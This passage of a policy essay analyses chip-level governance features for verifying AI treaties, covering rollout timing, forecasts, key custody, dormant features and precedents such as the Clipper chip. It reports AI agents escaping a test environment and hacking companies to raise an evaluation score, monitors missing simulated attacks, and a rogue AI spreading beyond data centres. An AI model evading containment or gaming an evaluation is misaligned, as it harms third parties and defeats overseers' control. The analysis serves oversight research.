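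Only a few companies would have to cooperate with the update, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The update would miss chips whose owners are unknown, the ones a treaty partner would worry about most.

Metering with a chip's existing counters would be weaker than using a feature designed into the hardware for that purpose. Ansari points out that the H100 already has counters for its operations, memory traffic and power use, and that a licence could cap each of them. This is the cheapest way to meter chips, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic rules on cooperative companies but weak against an adversary.

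Old chips can also be monitored without changing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be sufficient for governments to gather chips into known sites with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on power and networking, and to be able to cut a site's electricity as a last resort. It is still unclear whether outside measurements can verify every kind of old chip.

### If growth slows

All these results depend on growth continuing, because growth lowers the share of capacity without the feature more than the replacement of worn-out chips does. If capacity doubled only every two years, 33 percent would still lack the feature after two years and 11 percent after four, even if every new chip had it. If capacity did not grow and owners only replaced chips that wore out, the figures would be 67 and 45 percent.

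Growth has slowed since 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Supply could also limit growth, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. A shortage would give owners a reason to keep old chips longer, which would lower d as well as g.

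A treaty could deliberately stop growth by capping chip production, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would do. If a cap took effect soon after the governance feature appeared, most installed chips would still lack it, and few new chips would be added. Governments that want a production cap therefore have a stronger reason than others to build the feature into chips early, or to rely on retrofits and inspections.

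### How long manufacturing stays concentrated

The formula treats m as constant, but m depends on how many of the world's chips come from makers bound by the rule. Ansari warns that today's concentration of advanced manufacturing may not last, because China is spending heavily to end its dependence on a few foreign producers. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the growth of the rival's chip industry. If manufacturing spreads before the features are ready, governments may have good designs and no way to make chipmakers adopt them.

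Ansari expects the window for a mandate to last roughly as long as the 5.5 to 8 years that the most demanding features would take to develop and deploy, so those features could easily arrive too late. Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure, but they think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, partly because only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips and nobody could build a frontier chip factory in secret today. A bigger concern than secret factories is that China could build its factories openly and refuse to include the feature.

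So far the sales figures show little sign of dispersal. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, sold the equivalent of 180,000 H100s in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The world market grew almost as fast, so Huawei's share of new computing power rose only from about 3 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Huawei's sales also overstate what China could make alone, because the company relied on imported memory and TSMC processor dies until the United States tightened its export controls.

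Suppose makers outside the scheme supply 4 percent of new capacity now. If every other maker included the feature, about 14 percent of capacity would be uncovered after two years. If governments waited until outsiders supplied 20 percent, the uncovered share after two years would be 28 percent, and it could never fall below 20 percent.

A rule has to bind most chip makers throughout the rollout. If engineers start now, development takes the 18 months to 4 years that CNAS estimated, and coverage then takes three years, the rollout would end between mid-2031 and the end of 2033. A judgement that concentration will last through "the coming years" may not cover that whole period.

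## Warning time and short AI timelines

A rollout that ends between 2031 and 2033 is too late only if governments need the features before then. Warning time is the time between a signal that persuades decision-makers to act and when they need the feature. Lead time is the time from the decision to build the feature until enough working chips have it. If governments could count on the warning time being longer than the lead time, they could safely wait for the signal before deciding to build.

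### What counts as a warning

New AI capabilities usually give the earliest warning. On 7 April 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Such a result also sets a rough deadline, because rivals catch up. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models trail the leading ones by about eight months, and in August it expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. Eight months may be enough to write firmware but is far too short to design a chip.

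An incident is harder to dismiss, but it may leave little time before a worse one. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of agents with similar goals but more ability could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay appeared in September, so on that timeline governments would have roughly 8 to 14 months from the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

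Neither signal counts as a warning here until it changes what governments do. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. Amodei adds that many safety advocates had settled for measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls, because policymakers would not accept more while the danger was still hypothetical. The useful warning time is therefore usually shorter, and sometimes much shorter, than the time since the first good evidence.

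### The response to the July break-in

The break-in gives a rough measure of the delay. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The companies included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

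| Response | Date | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | 1 week |
| OpenAI pauses training of its models, according to Sam Altman | By August | Under 6 weeks |
| IFP publishes a plan for research on verification | August | Under 6 weeks |
| Amodei calls for an industry slowdown | September | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Six companies sign an accord at the White House | 29 September | 10 weeks |
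| Anthropic delays its next model and Amodei outlines legislation | 30 November | 19 weeks |
| A US rule requires a governance feature in AI chips | Not by 5 December | More than 19 weeks |

The quickest changes were ones a company could make alone. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI overhauled its response system after the break-in. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These changes needed no governance feature because OpenAI can already switch off its own agents. Such monitors can also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its own with 40 simulated attacks, and the monitor caught only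 8 of them every time.

The September agreement involved the government but left the companies to supervise themselves, even though the signatories included Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact, signed ten weeks after the incident, that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The White House also took steps that month towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

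Anthropic's delay on 30 November was also voluntary. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it will last at least six weeks and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that training could restart in January at the earliest.

Hardware rules had not changed by early December. The closest step was Senator Tim Scott's endorsement of the chip measures on 3 December, 135 days after the disclosure. But lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act 14 months before the break-in, and Political Wire describes the package as restrictions on sales to China. Rehman objects that some of the Act's deadlines are longer than the blogger's own estimate of how long advanced AI will take.

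This is weaker evidence that governments are slow than it looks, because the break-in did not obviously call for chip features. OpenAI's agents ran on computers OpenAI already controlled, so a location check would not have stopped them. Governments might move faster after an incident that smuggled chips had made possible. The economic stakes would still slow them down, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

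### How soon the need might come

Few people have tried to forecast when a treaty will need chip features. In early 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gave a 15 percent chance that the United States and China would both sign a treaty on AI development involving such features by 2030, rising to 30 percent if tamper-evident features are available by 2029. The post describes these numbers as based largely on intuition, but they are close to the illustrative 20 percent in the build-now rule, and the increase supports IFP's view that a deal is more likely if it can be verified.

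Most forecasters instead predict AI capabilities, which are a rough guide to when governments might want a treaty. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

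Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, then extrapolated several trends. An estimate of how good AI has become at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

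The group's forecasts also moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date when AI could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August, and even the group's most aggressive forecast that month gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7 times speed-up by November. These forecasters study the question full time and still changed their minds less than three months later, so a government can't rely on forecasts to decide when to start.

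Other forecasts are longer. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI will have automated more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have forecast full automation by 2028. IFP also noted in August that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, and that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders only a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the early dates.

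### The chance of being ready

Suppose that the need will come, but nobody knows when, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any given month if it hasn't arrived already. The time until the need then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If its average is θ years, the chance that the need comes more than L years from now is

e^(−L/θ)

If work starts today and the need arises in five years on average, a feature that takes one year to build has an 82 percent chance of being ready in time, one that takes three years has a 55 percent chance, and one that takes six years has a 30 percent chance. If the average is two years, the chances fall to 61, 22 and 5 percent.

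Waiting for a warning works only if the warning is also longer than L. Call the chance of that s. If the length of the warning doesn't depend on when the need comes, a government that waits has a chance of s × e^(−L/θ) of being ready. Subtracting this from the chance for a government that starts now gives q, the gain in readiness that appeared in the build-now rule:

q = (1 − s) × e^(−L/θ)

To estimate q, suppose warnings also follow an exponential distribution and last a year on average, near the middle of the 8 to 14 months implied by Amodei's September essay. Then s is e^(−L).

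| Lead time | Roughly the time needed for | Ready if started now (θ = 5) | q (θ = 5) | Ready if started now (θ = 2) | q (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Robust firmware licensing | 90% | 36% | 78% | 31% |
| 1 year | Timed location checks | 82% | 52% | 61% | 38% |
| 3 years | Tamper-evident enclosures, at the slow end | 55% | 52% | 22% | 21% |
| 6 years | New silicon in most of the world's chips | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |

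Starting early helps most for features with intermediate lead times. Engineers can often finish a quick feature after the warning, but a very slow one will probably be late even if they start today. Under these assumptions, the gain from starting early peaks at a lead time of about 1.8 years if the need is five years away on average, and about 1.1 years if it is two years away.

With the earlier illustrative figures for the other terms of the build-now rule, the expected benefit is $60 billion times q. For a feature that takes six years, the benefit is $18 billion if the average wait is five years and $3 billion if it is two. Spending $5 billion would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, so people who disagree only about AI timelines can reasonably disagree about whether to build.

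Each year of delay also multiplies the chance of being ready by the same factor, 0.82 when θ is five and 0.61 when it is two. Short timelines therefore make slow projects less valuable and any delay to quick ones more harmful. Projects also make no progress until someone works on them, and Forecasting AI Futures found no active projects on FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a rule-checking processor, in early 2026.

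The exponential distribution is convenient but crude, since it assumes that a need that has not yet arisen is as likely to arise in the first month as in any later one. If the need were certain to come between one and two years from now, a feature that takes one year to build would always be ready in time, and one that takes three years never would. With θ at two years, the formula instead gives them 61 and 22 percent chances of being ready. Nearly all of a slow feature's chance comes from cases where the need arises much later than average.

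### The case against new silicon

People who expect very advanced AI in 2027 can use the same arithmetic to argue against most of the hardware agenda. If the average time until the need is one year, a feature that takes three years to develop has a 5 percent chance of being ready in time, and one that takes six years has about a 0.25 percent chance. Forecasting AI Futures estimated in early 2026 that tamper-proof chips could be widespread between 2032 and 2037 at the earliest, and retrofitted tamper-evident hardware between 2029 and 2033. Waiting for governments to draft a policy first would add about a year. These dates rest partly on the CNAS estimates, so they are not independent confirmation, but they would have to be badly wrong for new chip designs to matter in 2027.

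On this view, engineers and officials should work on what could be in place within a year, including firmware, inspections and plans for turning data centres off. IFP notes that very few people work on verification, so if an engineer spends 2027 designing a guarantee processor, there may be nobody else to harden the firmware of chips already in use.

Emergency planning also covers threats that no AI chip feature can address. Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down a rogue AI is relatively straightforward while it remains in data centres. If copies have spread to personal computers, a licence built into Nvidia's accelerators would not help, and it is unclear whether anyone could stop them. The ideas Barnett and colleagues list for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

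The argument is a strong guide to what to do first but a much weaker reason to drop slower features, because the timing of the need is uncertain. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance to a world where the need is a year away on average and a 30 percent chance to one where it is five years away. A three-year feature then has about a 20 percent chance of being ready in time, and more than four-fifths of that chance comes from the slower world. With warnings as short as before, q is about 19 percent and the expected benefit is about $11 billion, which still exceeds the illustrative $5 billion cost. Only someone nearly certain of short timelines should drop the three-year features, and recent forecasts have changed too much to support that certainty.

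The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But chip features for a treaty matter mainly if governments slow it down, and a slowdown would give engineers more time.

### Building during a pause

Barnett and colleagues describe a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Governments deal with the emergency, then place the world's AI chips under a monitoring regime. They may have to shut off many chips if they have no good way to check what the chips are doing. Better verification would let them permit approved work, so society could safely use more AI.

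For such a plan, a feature that arrives after the pause begins is still useful. IFP reaches a similar view from a much less drastic starting point. It warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it, because governments that can't check compliance with a narrow limit will have to rely on a broad one. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking until the technology is ready.

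The benefit of starting early then becomes a shorter crude pause. Suppose the need comes in exactly one year and the feature takes three. Engineers who start today finish two years into the pause, while engineers who start when it begins finish three years in. More generally, if nobody starts before the pause, the crude phase lasts L years, and starting now shortens it on average by

θ × (1 − e^(−L/θ))

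With θ at two years and a lead time of three, starting early shortens the crude phase by about 1.6 years, from 3 years to about 1.4. With a six-year lead time, it shortens the phase from 6 years to about 4.1. Starting early therefore has some value even when the feature will almost certainly not be ready when the pause begins, and the simple readiness calculation leaves out this value.

The value of each saved year depends on how much harm a broad halt would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He sells AI, but even if he is only partly right, a year of needless shutdown could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A pause that allowed ordinary AI services and safety research to continue may also last longer, because companies and voters would have less reason to push for ending it.

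The argument fails if the pause ends before the feature is ready, and a crude pause may not last that long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Neither period is likely to be long enough for a three-year project that starts when the pause does.

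Scher and colleagues propose a global halt that could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would enforce it by finding existing chips, tracking new ones and checking how owners use them, drawing on intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. They think this would be technically sufficient today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Amodei, who wants a slower pace of development, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

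A very long pause also weakens the case for building early, because engineers could do all the work after it begins. In the example above, the early start decides whether governments get the feature in time only if the pause ends in its third year. If the pause ends sooner, the feature is too late either way. If it lasts longer, the early start saves one year of the pause. Supporters of early building therefore can't credit it with the full value of preventing a disaster during a long pause, since the crude measures would already be preventing it.

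Governance features that require new silicon have a further problem, because a pause might stop production of the chips that would carry them. Barnett and colleagues' other plan is a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips, which would leave a finished design with no new chips to go into. Firmware and hardware added around existing chips avoid this problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that enclosures in existing data centres would take one to three years, a range that also includes the lead times at which an early start helps most.

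## Shipping chips with features switched off

Chipmakers could build a governance feature into new chips and leave it switched off until someone with authority activates it. Such a dormant feature could give governments much of the benefit of an early start without restricting anyone yet. If a treaty or a crisis later made the feature necessary, chipmakers would already have done the slow work of designing the silicon and getting it into data centres.

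### How activation works

Under a scheme called Intel On Demand, Intel has sold processors with the circuits for some specialised tasks switched off, which customers could pay to activate. According to Linux kernel documentation, the customer first loads a certificate that the processor will use to check activation orders, then loads the order itself, a signed file for one function. If the processor's hardware finds the order genuine, it changes the processor's settings, and the function becomes fully active after the machine has been turned off and on again. The processor can then issue a certificate of its current licences and another showing how much the customer has used the activated functions.

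A governance feature could follow the same steps, but its designers would have to plan for owners who don't want it. They could keep it off with a fuse, a tiny link that can be blown once and never restored, but then the feature can be turned on only once, and turning it off again takes a second fuse. Signed firmware can switch it on and off any number of times, but whoever can sign firmware then controls the feature. Orders to switch it off also need serial numbers, as Petrie's firmware licences do. The root of trust has to sign the chip's confirmation that the feature is on.

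Delivering the order is harder. Intel's customers loaded the orders themselves because they wanted the extra functions, but a smuggler would not. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection. Operating licences avoid this problem because they expire without a signal. A dormant feature stays off until an order arrives, so it suits companies that have reasons to comply and data centres that inspectors can visit, but does little about chips that have already disappeared. Designers could make the feature activate itself unless it regularly receives an order to stay off, but the chip would then have an operating licence from the day of sale, and the feature would not really be dormant.

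### How much work remains

Chipmakers can ship a governance feature at different stages of completion. They can include only a hardware hook, such as a protected counter or a point in the circuit where firmware could later block work. They can include a complete but disabled function, which needs only an activation order. Or they can include a function that runs from the first day and reports on the chip but never blocks its work, whatever the report contains. For example, it could sign a count of the chip's operations.

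All three avoid the roughly three years needed for a major change to the silicon, and the further three or so before new chips make up 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. The table compares what remains to be done after a warning. It uses Petrie's estimate of up to a year for firmware and assumes that an emergency law takes six weeks. The six months allowed for a government to set up the servers and train the staff is a guess. The last column assumes, as before, that warnings last a year on average.

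| What the chip already has | What remains after the warning | Time needed | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | New silicon and everything below | At least 3 years | 5% at most |
| Hardware hook | Firmware, key procedures, servers, staff, legal authority | 1 year | 37% |
| Complete but disabled function | Key procedures, servers, staff, legal authority | 6 months | 61% |
| Function that reports but never blocks | Legal authority to act on the reports | 6 weeks | 89% |

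The reporting function can be put to use fastest because its servers and staff are already working. But owners have to accept it now, and it is ready only for uses that need just reports, such as checking a limit on training. If governments also wanted to stop chips, engineers would have to add that ability through firmware, which could again take up to a year. A disabled function could be ready in close to six weeks too if governments set up the servers and trained the staff beforehand.

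The licensing servers could be a substantial project. In one calculation in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and two licences a day for each block, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each block's allowance also resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a chip that restarted during an outage of the licensing service could not resume work until the service returned.

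### Who holds the keys

If the public key is part of the circuit, as in Petrie's design, governments have to choose the key holder before the factory makes the chip, perhaps years before they know what the treaty will say. Intel's method of loading a certificate later only partly postpones the choice. The chip still has to check the certificate against something built in, and whoever controls that can decide who gets the power to activate the features.

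The chipmaker is the simplest choice to hold the key, because it already signs the firmware. But its home government could order it to use the key, and foreign buyers know that. A government would have clearer legal authority, and courts could supervise it, but foreign buyers would trust it even less. That leaves Petrie's remedy, joint custody, in which several parties must sign.

The effect of joint custody depends on what the parties must sign. If the United States and China must both sign an activation order, either can block it, even if it is the one cheating. If the feature is already active and both must sign each licence, either can stop every chip that has it by withholding its signature. Letting each government sign alone removes that threat, but then each can license its own chips whatever it has promised. A larger group helps because, if signatures from any three of five parties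 are enough, no two parties can act alone or block the other three. However, it would be hard to find three other parties that both governments trust.

The holders can also lose the key. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once their licences ran out, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in different places, though each backup also adds to the risk of theft.

### When a chip loses contact

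An active feature needs a rule for chips that lose contact with the licensing service. If the chips keep working, an owner can evade the feature by unplugging a cable. If they stop, a broken cable or a cyberattack on the service can shut down a data centre that follows the rules. As a compromise, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore contact by satellite or bring new licences on a storage device.

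A longer licence gives honest operators more time to fix a problem before their chips stop, but it also gives cheaters more time to keep working. With a seven-day licence, a cheater could continue for up to a week after governments decide to stop it. A chip could also slow down instead of stopping, which would make a mistake less harmful but leave a determined cheater with some computing power. CNAS would use the mechanisms primarily on specialised data-centre chips, so most medical scanners and radar systems should be unaffected. If the function only reports information, a chip that loses contact keeps working, but inspectors have a reason to visit.

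### What happened to commercial versions

Nvidia has sold chips that restrict how their owners can use them. In February 2021, the company wanted more of its graphics cards to go to gamers and fewer to cryptocurrency miners (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The software for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. The limit applied only to new cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

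An Nvidia spokesman said that a secure check between the software, the firmware and the chip prevented anyone from removing the RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reports that the next month the company accidentally published a test version of its software with internal code that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the file, but copies stayed online. Miners later had software that bypassed the limit on other cards too.

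In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped relying on mining, Nvidia lifted the mining limit on its RTX 30-series GPUs through an ordinary software update. The release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* measured one card mining a similar currency and found that its speed rose from 75 million to 103 million calculations a second. If a maker can lift a restriction this quietly, a treaty partner can't rely on the maker's word that a feature is on and would need signed confirmations from the chips themselves.

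Customers objected that Intel's scheme seemed to charge them twice, because they had to pay to activate circuits already inside processors they had bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel archived the scheme's public code in November 2025, apparently ending it. About 15 years earlier, Intel had sold codes that unlocked extra memory and speed on one cheaper processor, but it quickly dropped that scheme too, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*. Buyers disliked these dormant circuits even though activating them could only improve their processors. A governance feature would probably meet more resistance, although a mandate covering every maker would leave buyers fewer alternatives.

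Smartphone theft locks did much better. Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock in September 2013. These figures came from officials campaigning for laws requiring the locks, and other things may also have reduced theft. But thieves switched to phones without a lock, which suggests that the lock had an effect. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung products rose as thefts of Apple's fell. In London, police data in Civil Service Quarterly's *Stop thief* (2014) show that the theft rate for Apple phones went from about twice Samsung's to about one and a half times Samsung's in 100 days. Chip smugglers would probably do the same, switching to older chips or to makers outside the scheme.

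The locks have also needed continued work. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* reports that a single smuggling ring sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China between 2024 and 2025, about 40 percent of all phones stolen in London at the time. By June 2026 Apple had changed its security worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse and had begun sharing their identifiers with the police. A governance feature would need similar upkeep, including a register of missing chips.

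The most important difference is that a phone's owner controls the lock. A lock like that would help a data centre whose chips had been stolen. But smugglers often buy chips through a shell company, so they would be the registered owners and control the lock.

### What buyers know

If a chipmaker hides a dormant feature, it is a backdoor, and anyone who finds it has reason to distrust the rest of the chip. Nvidia rejected hidden features in August 2025, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". It also objected to disclosed features, comparing a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia considers phone locks acceptable because they are optional and users control them.

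Users could not opt out of the mining limit or control it. But Nvidia announced it a week before the card went on sale, it affected only one use, and it could not disable a card remotely. These three conditions are a reasonable minimum for a governance feature that only meters or slows certain work, but an off-switch can't meet the third.

Nvidia's statement followed a dispute with China over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that Washington had let sales resume about two weeks earlier. The regulators' statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gave no technical evidence. The regulators relied on American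 lawmakers' calls for tracking features and on unnamed American experts who had said that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. China also wants to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. Either way, American proposals alone gave Beijing grounds for suspicion. If makers did ship dormant features, their denials about other chips would be harder to believe, because a chip with a disabled function behaves like a chip without one.

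Disclosure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A maker could publish the design, let buyers cut open sample chips to compare them with it, and give owners a signed statement that the feature is off. Governments could state in law when they may activate it. But buyers would still pay full price for a chip that someone else might restrict later. Tom's Hardware thought that limiting mining on cards Nvidia had already sold would have caused "major uproar", and activating a dormant feature would similarly restrict AI chips after their sale. Some buyers would want a discount or choose another supplier, and makers might prefer software that customers install voluntarily.

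### Keeping an unused feature working

Engineers find most faults in a system when people use it, so a firmware update can break a dormant feature without anyone noticing. Certificates also expire, staff who know the procedure leave, backups become unreadable, and the cryptography in the silicon can become outdated. Suppose the feature has a 20 percent chance each year of failing unnoticed. After five years without a test, it would have a 33 percent chance of working. In the build-now rule, this would cut u, the chance that the feature works and governments use it, from 0.3 to about 0.1, and raise the break-even chance of a treaty from 3 to 10 percent. If engineers tested the feature every year and fixed every fault, it would work about 90 percent of the time.

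A drill would have to go through the whole activation sequence. The key holders could sign a real activation order for a few hundred chips chosen at random in several data centres, time each step, check the signed confirmations and then turn the feature off. Other drills could cut a data centre's connection, leave out one key holder or restore a key from its backup. Each order should name individual chips and expire within hours, so that a mistake can't restrict the whole installed base. Observers from rival governments would see whether the feature works and how quickly the other side could stop their chips. The reporting function hardly needs such drills because its daily reports test most of it.

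OpenAI's controls on its own models give an idea of what frequent practice could achieve. The company described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Its central control system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, covers every research job in which a model generates output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the control system fails.

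The 35 seconds exclude the time spent deciding to halt. Under the 30-minute rule for false alarms that Axios reported in September, that decision can take about 50 times as long as the halt. OpenAI also owns or controls every part of the system and needs no other party's signature. Governments would first have to agree that someone had broken the rules, then gather their signatures, and then perhaps wait days for existing licences to expire. Timing drills from the first sign of a violation would show how much of the delay comes from the chips and how much from the people deciding.

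## The risk of fixing the wrong design too early

A chipmaker that ships a dormant feature has to settle the design before anyone knows exactly what governments will use it for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In Collingridge's example, a government could easily have changed car design in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause.

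Supporters of early building make a similar argument about AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that better algorithms and the spread of chips may leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to, and recommends low-cost steps now to keep the option of restraining it. But a governance feature is also a technology, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to it too.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply. Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can judge how much of it is worth paying for. The objection is weaker for chips than for cars in 1908, because engineers already know several ways a chip feature could go out of date.

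### How a design becomes hard to change

A design gets locked in as other people come to depend on it. Once chipmakers, verifiers and test laboratories all use one message format, they have to change it together or support two formats at once. Chip designers also buy many circuits as ready-made blocks, and a supplier that has written the tools and tests for one security block will charge to write them again for another. Companies that profit from the old design, such as those selling the verification service, have a reason to oppose a new one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the usual way control of a technology becomes harder.

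A law that specifies a method can keep it in use after a better one is known, because lawmakers have to amend the law first. Legislation can be slow, and Congress has already spent 19 months on the Chip Security Act.

Long service lives matter less for AI chips than for most hardware. The installed base is growing so fast that if every new chip used a corrected design, those chips could provide 90 percent of computing power within two to three years. But if a treaty capped chip production, chips with the flawed design would remain a large share for much longer.

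### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with an ordinary cipher. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a significant quantity. AT&T recalled the original model. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 1993) presented the programme as voluntary.

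The Clipper chip used a classified cipher called Skipjack. At the start of each call it sent a 128-bit packet containing its 32-bit serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's 80-bit key, and a 16-bit checksum. Police who intercepted the packet could recover the key with the help of two agencies, each holding a share of the chip's master key. To stop users from leaving the packet out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a packet with a valid checksum.

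Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that this check was easy to defeat. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random packets until one passed. The call would then be encrypted with the strong cipher, but the packet the police intercepted would be useless. The three fields filled the packet exactly, so a much longer checksum would have required a new format that phones already sold could not read.

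The government had fixed the design before outsiders could test it. NIST, the US standards agency, approved it as a federal standard on 4 February 1994, and Blaze was circulating a paper on the flaw in April. Independent cryptographers had examined the Skipjack cipher during the review and found it sound, but the flaw was in the scheme around it, and the details of that scheme were also classified.

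Blaze doesn't think the flaw alone killed Clipper. A database of users' keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt calls at almost no extra cost. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group. But NIST kept the standard until October 2015, then withdrew it because Skipjack was no longer approved for government use. By then Skipjack's 80-bit key was too short to be safe against faster computers, as Schneier (2016) noted in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*.

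### Intel's Memory Protection Extensions

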